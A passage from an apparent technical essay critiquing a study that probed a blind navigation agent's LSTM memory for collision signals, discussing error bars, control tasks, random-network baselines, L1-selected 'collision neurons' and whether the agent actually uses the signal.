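Reporting the base rate and the accuracy on forward steps would have answered most of these questions. Some recent probing work includes such comparisons. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) plots its probes' accuracy against the score for always choosing the more common class. For a probe that separates refusals from wrong answers, it also reports a balanced accuracy of 87.4%, to check that the probe isn't defaulting to "wrong".

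### How precise is the 98%?

The paper gives margins of error for the agent's navigation scores but none for the probe. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, which is the typical size of the error that comes from testing on a random sample:

√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n) = √(0.98 × 0.02 / 20,000) ≈ 0.001

This is 0.1 percentage points, less than the rounding in "98%". But the formula assumes that the samples are independent, and steps from the same episode are not. An agent sliding along a wall at one step is likely to be doing so at the next. One of the agents that Pham and colleagues tested with sliding on averaged 27.2 collision steps per episode in only 1.54 unbroken runs, or about 18 steps per run. The videos that accompany the 2023 study also show the blind agent's memory staying within one t-SNE cluster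 through a series of actions. If the probe misclassifies one step of a long slide, it may well misclassify the rest.

Miller recommends treating related samples as a cluster and including the correlations between them when calculating the standard error. On one reading test for language models, where many questions shared the same passage, this made the standard error three times as large. In the extreme case, where all the samples in a cluster are right or wrong together, each cluster counts as a single observation. If the probe's test samples came from 500 episodes (the paper doesn't give the number), the standard error in this extreme case would be about 0.6 points.

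Randomly cutting 200,000 samples to 20,000 helps somewhat, because the remaining steps are on average ten apart, but a long slide can still contribute several samples. Even the extreme figure of 0.6 points would leave the probe's accuracy well above the 95% baseline at a base rate of 5%. It would affect an estimate of recall more, because 0.6 points of accuracy is 120 samples, which at that base rate equals 12% of the collisions in the test.

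## Would an untrained network pass the same test?

A probe could score 98% on the blind agent's memory for three reasons. The probe might have enough adjustable weights to fit any labels. Passing the agent's inputs through any recurrent network of this size, trained or not, might make them easy to read. Or learning to navigate might have organised the memory so that collisions stand out. Only the last reason would justify saying that the agent "has learned a collision sensor", and the probe's accuracy alone doesn't show which reason is correct.

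### Could the probe have fitted any labels?

Suppose someone replaced the collision flags with coin flips. With few enough examples, the probe could still fit them perfectly. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how few. If a flat boundary has D adjustable numbers and there are N points with no special alignments, the number of ways it can divide them into two classes is

C(N, D) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose D−1)]

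where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things from n. There are 2ᴺ possible labellings in total. For four points on a flat sheet, the boundary is a line with D = 3 (two weights and b), and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two impossible labellings are those that put opposite corners in the same class. The four forward steps that defeated a linear probe on the raw inputs are a case of this. Plotted by heading and northward displacement, they form a parallelogram with the two free steps at opposite corners.

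When N is 2D, the boundary can produce half of all labellings. The blind agent's probe has 3,072 weights plus b, so D is 3,073 and the threshold is 6,146 points. With this many dimensions, the share of labellings that are separable drops abruptly, from nearly all at 5,500 points to practically none at 7,000.

Wijmans and colleagues fitted their probe to a million points. If the labels had been coin flips, an ordinary least-squares fit would have got only about 52% of its training examples right, and 50% in new houses. The ten-neuron probe has 11 adjustable numbers, so its threshold is 22 points. Memorising labels is therefore not a serious explanation of either result.

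### Control tasks

A test in new houses doesn't rule out every shortcut, because some things recur in every house. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies this problem in language models, where researchers use probes to read a word's part of speech from the model's internal state. Most words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences, so a probe can do well by identifying the word and looking up its usual part of speech, even if the model represents no grammar.

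"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" introduced control tasks to measure how well a probe can do by memorising. Each distinct word receives one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on the language model ELMo scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added a tenth of a point on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising, which is a good argument for the linear probe that the blind-agent study used. Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers,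 as Alain and Bengio had done.

In a control task for collisions, the last action and the heading could replace the word, since the agent has the same actions and the same 36 possible headings in every house. Researchers could give each heading a fixed random label, "collision" or "no collision", for all forward steps taken in that direction. They would keep the overall share of collisions the same, leave turns as "no collision", and fit the same probe to the same memories. A high score would mean that the probe can learn an arbitrary list of headings.

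Such a list wouldn't help much with real collisions, because headings are relative to the start of the episode and the walls of a new house could face any way. A bigger worry is that a probe can raise its score just by learning that turns never cause collisions. To control for this, researchers could shuffle the real collision flags among forward steps with the same heading. A probe trained on the shuffled flags could still learn that turns never cause collisions and that collisions are more common at some headings, but it would have nothing to learn about individual steps. If the probe trained on the real flags scored higher, the difference would come from telling collisions apart from free forward steps.

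*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control on language models, replacing the action and heading with a state's position in a chain of reasoning. The real probes scored an average of 0.284 higher than the shuffled ones in one model and 0.263 higher in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

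*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control task, so the best possible model only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a network's internal state can't contain the information the random task requires. This objection applies to the heading control, because the agent receives its heading at every step. Success on a list of headings might therefore reflect what is in the memory as much as the power of the probe.

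A more basic limit of selectivity is that it doesn't show where the information came from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". But an untrained network's representation can also encode the property. Hewitt and Liang measured a linear probe's selectivity at 20.6 points on a recurrent network with random weights, although that network received trained word vectors as input.

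### Why random weights might be enough

The four forward steps also show how an untrained network could help a linear probe. Let h be the heading, +1 for north and −1 for south, and let d be the northward displacement in full steps, which is +1, −1 or 0. No weighted sum of h and d separates the free steps from the blocked ones. But (h + d)² is 4 for both free steps and 1 for both blocked steps, so the probe can separate them using a single number that behaves like this square.

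A random network has many units, each of which applies a curved function to a different random mixture of the inputs. A weighted sum of enough of their outputs can closely approximate the square, even though the network doesn't contain its exact value. An LSTM's gates also multiply one mixture by another, even when their weights are random.

Engineers use this effect in a method called reservoir computing. They feed a sequence of inputs into a fixed, random recurrent network (the reservoir) and train only a linear readout of its state. The recurrent connections keep traces of earlier inputs, so the readout can depend on recent inputs as well as the current one. In a well-behaved reservoir, older traces gradually fade.

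Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested untrained networks on sentences. They passed trained word vectors through LSTMs and other encoders with random weights, then trained a simple classifier on the output. Over ten standard tasks, the best random encoder for each task trailed InferSent, a trained encoder, by an average of only 1.7 points. From a random LSTM's output, a classifier could identify the tense of the main verb 86.6% of the time, against 86.8% for InferSent. It did much worse at telling whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, scoring 55.2%, compared with 69.4% for the best trained encoder and 50% for guessing.

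A random LSTM may keep enough information for a probe to detect collisions, even though the similar task of detecting swapped words suggests it might struggle. Both tasks depend on comparing neighbouring inputs, but the sentence encoders had to squeeze a whole sentence into one set of numbers, while the collision probe reads the memory straight after the step in question. The previous position therefore has to survive for only one step. In an LSTM with small random weights, the gates are about half open, so each cell keeps roughly half of its old value at each step. That may be enough to compare two successive positions, but after ten steps only about a thousandth is left, which is far too little to remember a house.

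Precision could be a harder problem, because a collision changes the position reading only slightly, and the random network would have to preserve that difference through three layers. But the simulator has no noise, so a probe could in principle amplify the difference with large weights. A probe on a random network could probably detect many head-on collisions, especially if the simulator used blocking. It is hard to guess whether it would get anywhere near 98%, so it would be much better to run the control.

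### The untrained controls that the study did run

Wijmans and colleagues reported no control with an untrained network for the collision probe. They ran such controls in their map experiments, citing Wieting and Kiela as the reason.

In one of these experiments, the blind agent first walked from a starting point to a goal. The researchers then copied its final memory into a second agent and sent that agent on the same journey. The second agent had the same design and had been trained to navigate with inherited memories. It reached an SPL of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first.

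Part of this 22-point gain did not come from the inherited memory; for example, the second agent attempted only journeys that the first had completed. Two controls give a fairer comparison. In one, the second agent started with an empty memory (all zeros). In the other, it received the memory of an untrained network that had been given the same inputs as the first agent at every step of its path. With the trained agent's memory, the second agent scored 13 points higher on SPL and 4 points higher on success than in either control, and the untrained memory was no better than the empty one. The inherited memory was equally useful for the journey back from the goal to the start.

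The second agent saved distance mainly by skipping excursions, in which the first agent had gone out and come back. The researchers marked excursions by hand in 216 episodes and found at least one in 62% of the episodes. The excursions averaged 101 steps. The second agent also cut across floor that the first had never visited.

For the other experiment, the researchers trained a network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, marking each spot within 2.5 metres of its path as free or not. This decoder was a multi-layer network, so it was much more powerful than a linear probe and could learn for itself what houses usually look like. The researchers scored the maps by overlap:

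overlap = area that is free on both maps / area that is free on at least one

Decoding the trained agent's memory gave an average overlap of 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the untrained memory. Both were decoded with the same kind of decoder, so what the decoder learned about houses in general can't explain the difference.

These controls are quite convincing evidence that training produced the map-like memory, but they are weak evidence about collisions. A random LSTM mostly loses what happened hundreds of steps ago, which a map depends on, but it best retains the last two positions, where a collision shows up. An untrained LSTM could therefore easily fail on maps and still do well on collisions.

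In a third comparison, the researchers repeated the map decoding with an agent that had a depth camera. This time the untrained memory had higher overlap than the trained one, 42.9% against 40.1%, but lower balanced accuracy, 53.1% against 61.8%.

The two measures can disagree because correctly marked obstacles don't count toward overlap. If 43% of the area is free, a decoder that marks everything as free gets an overlap of 43% without using the memory, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, which is chance level. The untrained memory's scores are close to this pattern. Wijmans and colleagues concluded that the experiment gave no convincing evidence either way about maps in sighted agents. A collision probe could have a similar problem, because when collisions are rare, a probe that always predicts "no collision" has high plain accuracy.

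For collisions, then, the untrained control should use balanced accuracy, and the random network should receive the inputs from the trained agent's own episodes. If it chose its own actions, it would wander differently and hit things at a different rate. Suppose the probe had a balanced accuracy of 95% on the trained agent's memory. The untrained control could come out in several ways:

| Untrained control | What it would mean |
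|---|---|
| About 50% | Training made collisions linearly readable |
| 80% | The inputs and the network's design account for much of the score, and training added 15 points |
| About 95% | The probe's score is no evidence that training added anything |
| Clearly above 95% | Training made collisions harder to read, perhaps because the memory now holds other things |

### A test with 19 random networks

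A single random network might be unusually good or bad, so it is better to use several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this idea into a formal test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis reported brain activity related to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many spots in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared active by chance. The paper argues that studies of neural networks produce similar false discoveries, and that researchers should run their whole analysis on networks known to have learned nothing.

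For the collision probe, the test would go as follows:

1. Create B networks with the blind agent's design and random weights.
2. Feed each of them the inputs recorded from the trained agent's episodes.
3. Fit a new probe to each network's memory, using the same procedure every time.
4. Count how many of these probes score at least as high as the probe on the trained agent.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

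With 19 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, which happens when the trained network beats them all. If one random network matches or beats it, p is 2/20, or 0.10. If four do, p is 0.25. The formula works because, if training made no difference, the trained network would be one more draw from the same pool and would have a 1 in 20 chance of coming first. The test takes little compute because it requires no further training of agents.

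A p-value can be small even when the effect is tiny. If all 19 random networks scored between 97.5% and 97.9%, the trained network's 98% would give p = 0.05, but training would have added almost nothing. The size of the gap between trained and random networks matters at least as much as the p-value, and so does the gap's consistency across trained agents. The margins of error in the memory-transplant experiment came from five pairs of agents, so several trained agents were available for this comparison.

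*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to BERT, a language model, using 100 random versions of it. Linear probes predicted from each layer whether a film review was positive or negative. They did much better than guessing on all layers of the trained model, but their results on every layer were statistically indistinguishable from those on the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. Comparing a probe with guessing, as the blind-agent study did, can therefore make a result look much stronger than it is.

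The control's score is only an estimate. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to look for signs that language models had seen test questions during training. One comparison had a p-value of 0.0075, assuming the baseline was known exactly. When Braun re-estimated the baseline on different random splits of the data and accounted for its variation, the p-value rose to 0.0745, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. For collisions, it would make sense to repeat the comparison with different samples of episodes and different random networks.

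### Raw inputs and training checkpoints

A network's input can be a tougher baseline than an untrained network, because random layers can make information harder to read. In another experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the internal state of a small language model. The model's input vectors accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, but after they passed through layers with random weights, the figure fell to about 38%. A trained layer that reached 42% would have beaten the random network but not the input.

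The collision probe therefore needs baselines that skip the network. A probe that receives only the last action would show how much of the 98% comes from turns and the base rate. A linear probe on the current and previous inputs together would show how much collision information is readable without nonlinear processing. This second probe can't be perfect, as the four forward steps prove, but it could be fairly accurate. Researchers could also keep the trained layers that prepare the inputs and randomise only the LSTM, to find out whether the LSTM had learned anything relevant.

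Testing checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, would show how the probe's accuracy changes as the agent learns. If accuracy started at 70% in the untrained network and rose as the agent became a better navigator, it would be hard to attribute the improvement to the probe or the network's design. If accuracy started at 98% and stayed there, training could hardly be the cause.

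*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) makes a comparison of this kind for agents that forage for food and water in a simulated world while avoiding predators. Each agent had a recurrent memory of 512 units and saw only its immediate surroundings. The researchers used linear decoders to estimate from this memory where the agent had been or would be, relative to its starting point. The decoders beat a simple baseline for up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, and they became more accurate as the agents trained.

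The collision probe lacks evidence of this kind, but the foraging agents' improvement during training was not a by-product of learning to forage. The researchers had also trained these agents to report their own position, using the correct answer as a label. When they removed this extra objective, decoding fell to the level of the baseline. The blind agent never received collision labels, so an improvement in decoding during its training would mean more, but the foraging result shows that training for reward alone doesn't always make useful information easy to read.

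The foraging study's early agents died sooner, so the researchers had to restrict the comparison over training to a limited range of steps. Feeding the same recorded episodes to every checkpoint of the blind agent could avoid this.

### If a random network did just as well

If random networks reached 98%, the probe would be no evidence that the blind agent had learned to detect collisions. Training could still have changed something, because two networks can get the same score for different reasons.

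Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe could identify parts of speech from a random recurrent network with 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as the 96.6% from ELMo's trained second layer. But the trained layer's selectivity was 31.4 points, compared with 20.6 for the random network. The probe on the random network apparently relied more on recognising individual words, while the trained layer provided information closer to grammar. Similarly, a probe might detect collisions in a random memory by combining faint traces of the last two positions across thousands of numbers, and detect them in the trained memory from a few numbers that respond to collisions directly.

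Some tests could tell these cases apart. In earlier work that Hewitt and Liang describe, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that trained networks clearly beat untrained ones when the probe had fewer examples to learn from. The collision probe had a million examples, enough to hide such a difference, so the comparison is worth repeating with a thousand. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) accounts for this with a single score, based on how compactly the labels can be encoded with the help of the network's internal state. The encoding is longer if a probe needs many examples before it predicts well. Researchers could also apply the ten-neuron selection to random networks. If the best ten neurons there did much worse than 96%, training would at least have concentrated the signal.

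If random connections already supplied a collision signal, training also might not have needed to build one. It could have adjusted only the later weights that turn memory into actions. The agent would then have learned to respond to collisions without learning to detect them, and no probe of its memory, with or without an untrained control, would reveal this.

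## Are there collision neurons?

Wijmans and colleagues list "collision detection neurons" in their abstract among the things that emerged in the agent's memory. Their evidence is that a probe limited to ten of the 3,072 numbers still scored 96%. This shows that ten numbers are enough for a fairly good probe. The name also suggests that these ten are special and that each of them responds to collisions, but the way the researchers chose them supports neither claim.

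### What an L1 penalty selects

Suppose that neurons A and B carry nearly the same signal. After a collision, A rises by 1 and B by 0.98, and the probe has to add 2 to its total to answer "collision". It can do this with A, with B, or with both:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Sum of weights (L1 penalty) | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.02 | 2.04 |
| 0 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 4.16 |

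The L1 penalty is lowest when the probe puts all its weight on A, so B gets a weight of zero even though it is almost as good. A penalty on squared weights would have kept both. With a different million examples, B might be slightly better, and the probe would then keep B and drop A. If 300 neurons carried near-copies of the signal, the penalised probe might still keep only one. Ten is therefore the number of neurons a probe needs, and far more could carry the information.

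A neuron can also have a large weight without detecting collisions. In the score a − f / 0.25, a is 1 if the last action was "forward" and f is the distance moved in the direction the agent was facing. A neuron that tracks a is high on every forward step, blocked or free. A neuron that tracks f is high on free forward steps and low on turns and head-on collisions. Neither identifies collisions by itself, but the difference between them does. The paper reports the accuracy of the ten neurons together, not of each one alone, so they could be ten collision detectors or parts of a more general record of movement.

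Some of the ten may even belong to the same unit. In an LSTM,

hidden value = output gate × tanh(cell value)

where the gate is between 0 and 1 and tanh squeezes the cell value into the range from −1 to 1. While the gate is open, the two values rise and fall together, so one unit can supply two near-copies of a signal. The 3,072 "neurons" are really 1,536 units, and the ten could come from as few as five. When the gate is closed, the hidden value is close to zero whatever the cell contains, so a probe can pick up a signal that the rest of the network doesn't receive at that step. The paper doesn't state how many of the ten are cell values, or which of the three layers they are in.

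### The sentiment neuron

An earlier claim about an LSTM shows how this can go wrong. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) described a network trained to predict the text of Amazon reviews. Using classifiers with an L1 penalty, the researchers found a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit was 92.30% accurate, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They took this to suggest that the unit held almost all the information the network retained about sentiment.

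The case for the sentiment neuron looked stronger than the case for the collision neurons. Cutting 4,096 units to one raised the error rate by only about 8%, from 7.12% to 7.70%, whereas cutting the blind agent's memory to ten numbers doubled it, from 2% to 4%. But when Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs and refitted the classifier, its accuracy hardly changed:

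| Reviews | All neurons | Sentiment neuron removed | Sentiment neuron alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.8% | 91.9% | 88.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.5% | 87.0% | 84.5% |
| Customer reviews | 91.4% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| IMDB | 92.3% | 91.8% | 91.5% |

They also fitted 1,000 classifiers to random sets of 100 neurons, and most of these beat the sentiment neuron on the Stanford reviews. When they discarded neurons in order of weight, starting with the largest, the last 100 or so still did as well as the sentiment neuron. The sentiment neuron was real, and a similar one appeared when they retrained the network, but other neurons carried much of the same information.

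### Three checks for the blind agent

Similar checks would show whether the blind agent encodes collisions in a few neurons or redundantly across many. These checks should use balanced accuracy, because if collisions are rare enough, a probe could reach 96% accuracy by always predicting that there was no collision.

1. Remove the ten neurons and refit the probe on the rest. The hidden and cell values of each unit should go together, or a near-copy may stay behind. If balanced accuracy falls to about 50%, the code is compact. If it barely moves, the code is redundant, and removing the next-best ten, and the ten after that, would show how far the information spreads.
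2. Fit probes to 1,000 random sets of ten neurons. Only about 3% of these sets would include any of the original ten, so their scores would show how well ordinary neurons do.
3. Repeat the selection on other trained agents. The neurons of two agents don't correspond one to one, but researchers can compare how many each agent's probe needs and how accurate it is with them. They can also repeat the selection on the same agent with new episodes. If a different ten come out each time, the choice among them was largely arbitrary.

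The third check tests something different from the first. Finding ten good neurons in every agent would show that training tends to produce them, but not that the agent keeps its collision information only in them. The sentiment neuron, for example, came back after retraining and was still redundant.

### What the four clusters add

The t-SNE plot can't replace these checks, because the researchers used the collision labels to choose the ten neurons it shows. A plot of all 3,072 numbers would have been a better test, and so would a comparison with a plot of the best ten neurons from an untrained network.

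The method also tends to exaggerate gaps, and *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* explains why. To measure how close two points are, t-SNE calculates exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and divides it by the total for all the other points. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the plot doesn't change. Suppose squared distances are 1 within clusters and 4 between them, so that points in different clusters are twice as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 100 to both makes them 101 and 104, so points in different clusters are now only 1.5% farther apart, but t-SNE can still produce exactly the same plot.

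This extreme case requires many dimensions, because 20,000 points can't all be nearly the same distance from one another in a ten-dimensional space. So the blind agent's clusters are probably real. The paper also cites earlier proofs that t-SNE shows clusters when the original data are well separated.

The two clusters for turns are more informative than the one for collisions. If all ten neurons responded only to collisions, turns would share a cluster with free forward steps. Instead, turns form two clusters of their own, presumably left and right. The researchers didn't select neurons for encoding turn direction, since it doesn't help predict collisions, but at least some of the ten must encode it.

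This suggests that the neurons encode the last action and its outcome together: turned left, turned right, moved forward, or tried to move forward and was blocked. They might encode the turning direction only weakly, since t-SNE can turn a small but consistent difference into a wide gap. It may also be that a few of the ten neurons detect only collisions and the others track actions. A table of just 40 numbers, giving each neuron's average value in each of the four cases, would largely settle this.

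### Selective neurons may not matter

Even a neuron that responds only to collisions might make little difference to what the agent does. The best-known evidence for this kind of gap comes from image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each neuron favours one class of image:

selectivity = (average for its favourite class − average for the rest) / (average for its favourite class + average for the rest)

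A neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The researchers then set neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network did. In a network that read handwritten digits, selectivity was almost unrelated to the drop in performance (correlation 0.095). In networks that classified small photographs, zeroing more selective neurons tended to hurt performance less (correlation −0.428), mostly because of the early layers.

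Later results are mixed. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) describes work in which removing a selective neuron lowered accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, so the effect didn't show in overall accuracy. It also cites a study of language networks in which the selective neurons mattered more than the rest. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that removing one neuron may do nothing if others carry the same information. It adds that removing neurons from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn them.

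Ranadive and colleagues studied an image classifier throughout its training. Selectivity rose sharply in the first few passes through the data, then fell everywhere except in the last part of the network. Suppressing selectivity from the start impaired learning, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. They concluded that many of the selective neurons in a trained network are left over from early training. But in the last part of the network, selective neurons remained important throughout training.

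Collision neurons in the blind agent could also be leftovers, perhaps from a time when the agent constantly bumped into things and had no better strategy. This is speculative, because the image studies concern classes that the networks were trained to name, whereas the blind agent never has to report a collision. Morcos and colleagues caution that they tested selectivity only for classes.

### Place cells in a network that never navigates

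Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about navigation in animals. A rat's brain contains neurons called place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot, head-direction cells, which fire when it faces a particular way, and border cells, which fire when it is near a wall. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, a study in eLife, tested whether such cells also appear in networks that have nothing to do with navigation.

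The researchers moved a camera around a virtual laboratory, taking 24 views from each of 289 positions, and fed the pictures to networks built to recognise objects. Linear decoders could use the networks' internal values to estimate the camera's position, direction and distance from the nearest wall. The decoders beat simple guesses even when the networks had random weights. Many units also met the usual criteria for place, head-direction or border cells, often for more than one of these types.

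The researchers then removed the units that best fitted each description and refitted the decoders. The decoders performed only slightly worse, and no worse than when the same number of units were removed at random. Removing the units with the largest decoder weights had a bigger effect, but the decoders still worked with a large share of those units gone. Wijmans and colleagues also ranked neurons by weight, so their ten are probably more useful to a probe than a random ten. The eLife result suggests that the other neurons could still contain much information about collisions.

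eLife published three reviewers' comments with the study. One reviewer found that the results convincingly supported its claims about cell types, but the other two thought it claimed too much. One of these two argued that reading a position from many weakly tuned units is not surprising and doesn't amount to spatial cognition. To show that the cells are superfluous, the researchers would need a network that navigates, and would have to damage the tuned units and see whether it still could. The reviewer also objected that showing that a null model exists isn't enough without a numerical comparison between it and the brain. The researchers replied that they were not proposing a model of the brain, only a null hypothesis that claims about special cell types should have to beat.

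Both sides are partly right, and the blind agent is a better test case than an object recogniser because the agent navigates. The same reviewer defended names like "place cell" as labels for what researchers observe, without implying anything about what the cells are for. "Collision neuron" would be a fair label in this sense if each of the ten neurons tracked collisions by itself, which the paper doesn't show.

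### What the ten neurons are good for

Ari Morcos, who led the 2018 study of image classifiers, is also an author of the blind-agent paper. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) had already warned against reading too much into single neurons and attractive pictures. They ranked hypotheses about selective neurons from very weak to strong. A prediction that such neurons exist counts as weak, because they might exist even if the network doesn't need them. A stronger hypothesis predicts how much worse the network will perform without them, and on which inputs. It also compares single neurons with directions that combine many neurons.

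By this standard, the claim about collision neurons is weak. A strong version might predict that disabling the ten neurons would harm the agent's navigation just after it hits something but not in open space. It might also predict whether disabling the full probe's direction, which draws on all 3,072 numbers, would do more or less harm. Still, Leavitt and Morcos allow that finding that something exists means more when there was good reason to doubt it. The blind agent has no touch sensor and never receives a collision label, so a readable collision signal is more interesting in this agent than it would be in one with bumpers.

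The best argument for the selection is that it gives later experiments a starting point. Leavitt and Morcos praise GAN dissection, a 2019 method that found groups of units in an image-generating network that control whether objects such as windows or people appear in its pictures. Researchers had to find the units before they could change them. In the blind agent, changing ten numbers leaves the other 99.7% of the memory unchanged, including most of whatever the agent has stored about the layout of the house. If the agent's behaviour then changed, damage to the rest of its memory would be a less likely explanation.

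If the agent behaved as before after the change, it might not use the collision signal, or it might be getting a copy of the signal from other neurons in the memory. Refitting the probe without the ten neurons would show whether such copies exist, so it makes sense to do this before experimenting on the agent itself.

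## Does the agent use the signal when it chooses its next move?

A network can hold information that does not affect its behavior. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks trained to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. Yet when they froze one of these networks, a recurrent one, a probe could tell past from present tense in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For a network trained on mixed tenses, the figure was 82.9%.

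Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was still about the same whether or not tense could help.

The researchers also built an artificial version of the task, in which a network had to judge whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe predicted whether a string contained one with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less information about the c and did the task just as well.

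The blind agent's memory has 3,072 numbers, which leaves plenty of room for unused information. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the c was in the input and the network only had to retain it, whereas a collision has to be worked out from successive positions. If untrained networks turned out not to compute collisions, something in training must have favoured building the signal.

Even if the network contains a collision signal, the signal might not affect the agent's moves. The training algorithm uses the network's estimate of future reward to calculate whether an action turned out better than expected. Hitting a wall usually means a longer route, so a collision signal would improve the estimate. But the estimate plays no part in choosing a move, so training could have produced a collision signal that is used only for the estimate.

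### What the agent's behaviour suggests

We would expect an agent that uses the collision signal to follow walls, but an agent could also end up beside a wall without using it. If the simulator allowed sliding, an agent that kept heading for the goal would slide along any wall in its way without responding to the contact. It would need to respond differently only when it got stuck, either in a corner or at the point on the wall nearest the goal.

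Wijmans and colleagues also tested how much memory the agent needs, by limiting it to its last k observations. At every step they reset the memory to zero, fed in those k observations in order, and let the agent choose a move from the resulting memory. With k = 1 the agent failed almost completely, which shows only that it needs memory for something. It can't detect a collision from a single position reading, but it also has no record of where it has been or which way it was following a wall, and any of these limits could explain the failure.

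The agent's performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000. If it needed memory only to detect collisions by comparing successive positions, its performance would have leveled off at about k = 2, so collision detection alone can't explain how well it navigates. But this isn't evidence against the agent using the signal, because its long memory may consist partly of old collisions, which it could remember only if it had detected them when they happened.

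The agent had trained with unlimited memory, so limiting its memory in the test put it in an unfamiliar situation. To account for this, the researchers also trained new agents with a fixed memory limit. These did better than the original agent under the same limit, but even with 256 steps, the longest limit feasible for the researchers, they didn't match an agent with unlimited memory. The sudden cut therefore doesn't fully explain the need for a long memory.

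Another experiment, a version of the memory transplant, nearly removed collision detection by giving the second agent no position or heading readings. The agent's only new information at each step was its own previous action, so it couldn't tell a free step from a blocked one. After training this way, it still often completed journeys of up to 5 metres, which suggests that a good stored map can partly make up for not sensing collisions over short distances. The agent did worse on longer journeys, but those failures can't be blamed on undetected collisions, because it also had no position readings to correct its course.

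None of these experiments separates the collision signal from everything else in the memory. That would require changing the signal while leaving the rest alone, and the paper reports no such intervention on either the ten neurons or the direction the full probe found.

### How a signal could reach the next move

The probe used all 3,072 numbers in the three-layer LSTM's state, but the layer that chooses the action receives only the top layer's 512 hidden values. The other 2,560 numbers can affect the current move only through those 512, so any part of the collision signal that doesn't reach them in time can influence only later moves. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the signal reaches the action layer. Fitting a probe to the 512 values alone would be an easy way to check.

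Most changes to those 512 values make no difference to the current move either. The action layer gives each action a score, u · h + b, where h stands for the 512 values and u and b are that action's weights. It converts the scores into probabilities so that, for example,

log(p_left / p_forward) = (u_left − u_forward) · h + (b_left − b_forward)

The choice of move depends only on the differences between the four scores, and only three of those differences are independent. A change to the 512-dimensional h therefore affects the current choice only if it has a component in a particular three-dimensional subspace. A probe could read a collision signal that lay entirely in the other 509 dimensions, even though that signal would not affect the current move. The signal could still affect later moves, because the LSTM receives its own hidden values again at the next step.

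With the agent's weights, researchers could calculate how strongly the signal affects the current move. They would average h over collisions, subtract its average over free forward steps, and take the dot product of the difference with (u_left − u_forward). If the result were 2, the odds of turning left rather than going forward would be e² ≈ 7.4 times as high after a collision as after a free step. An agent that favoured "forward" by 4 to 1 after a free step would then favour "left" by almost 2 to 1 after a collision.

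A value near zero for both turns would mean that the way h differs after a collision doesn't, on average, make the agent more likely to turn immediately. A large value would be harder to interpret, because an agent that has just collided differs in other ways from one that hasn't. For instance, it is closer to a wall and may have been following that wall for some time. To find out whether the collision signal itself affects the agent's next move, researchers have to change the signal.

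### Removing the signal

The simplest intervention removes the probe's direction from the memory:

m′ = m − (m · ŵ) ŵ

Here m is the memory and ŵ is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1. The original probe then gives the same answer whether or not the agent has collided. If the agent started pushing repeatedly into walls, one might conclude that it needs the collision signal, and if its behavior didn't change, that it doesn't.

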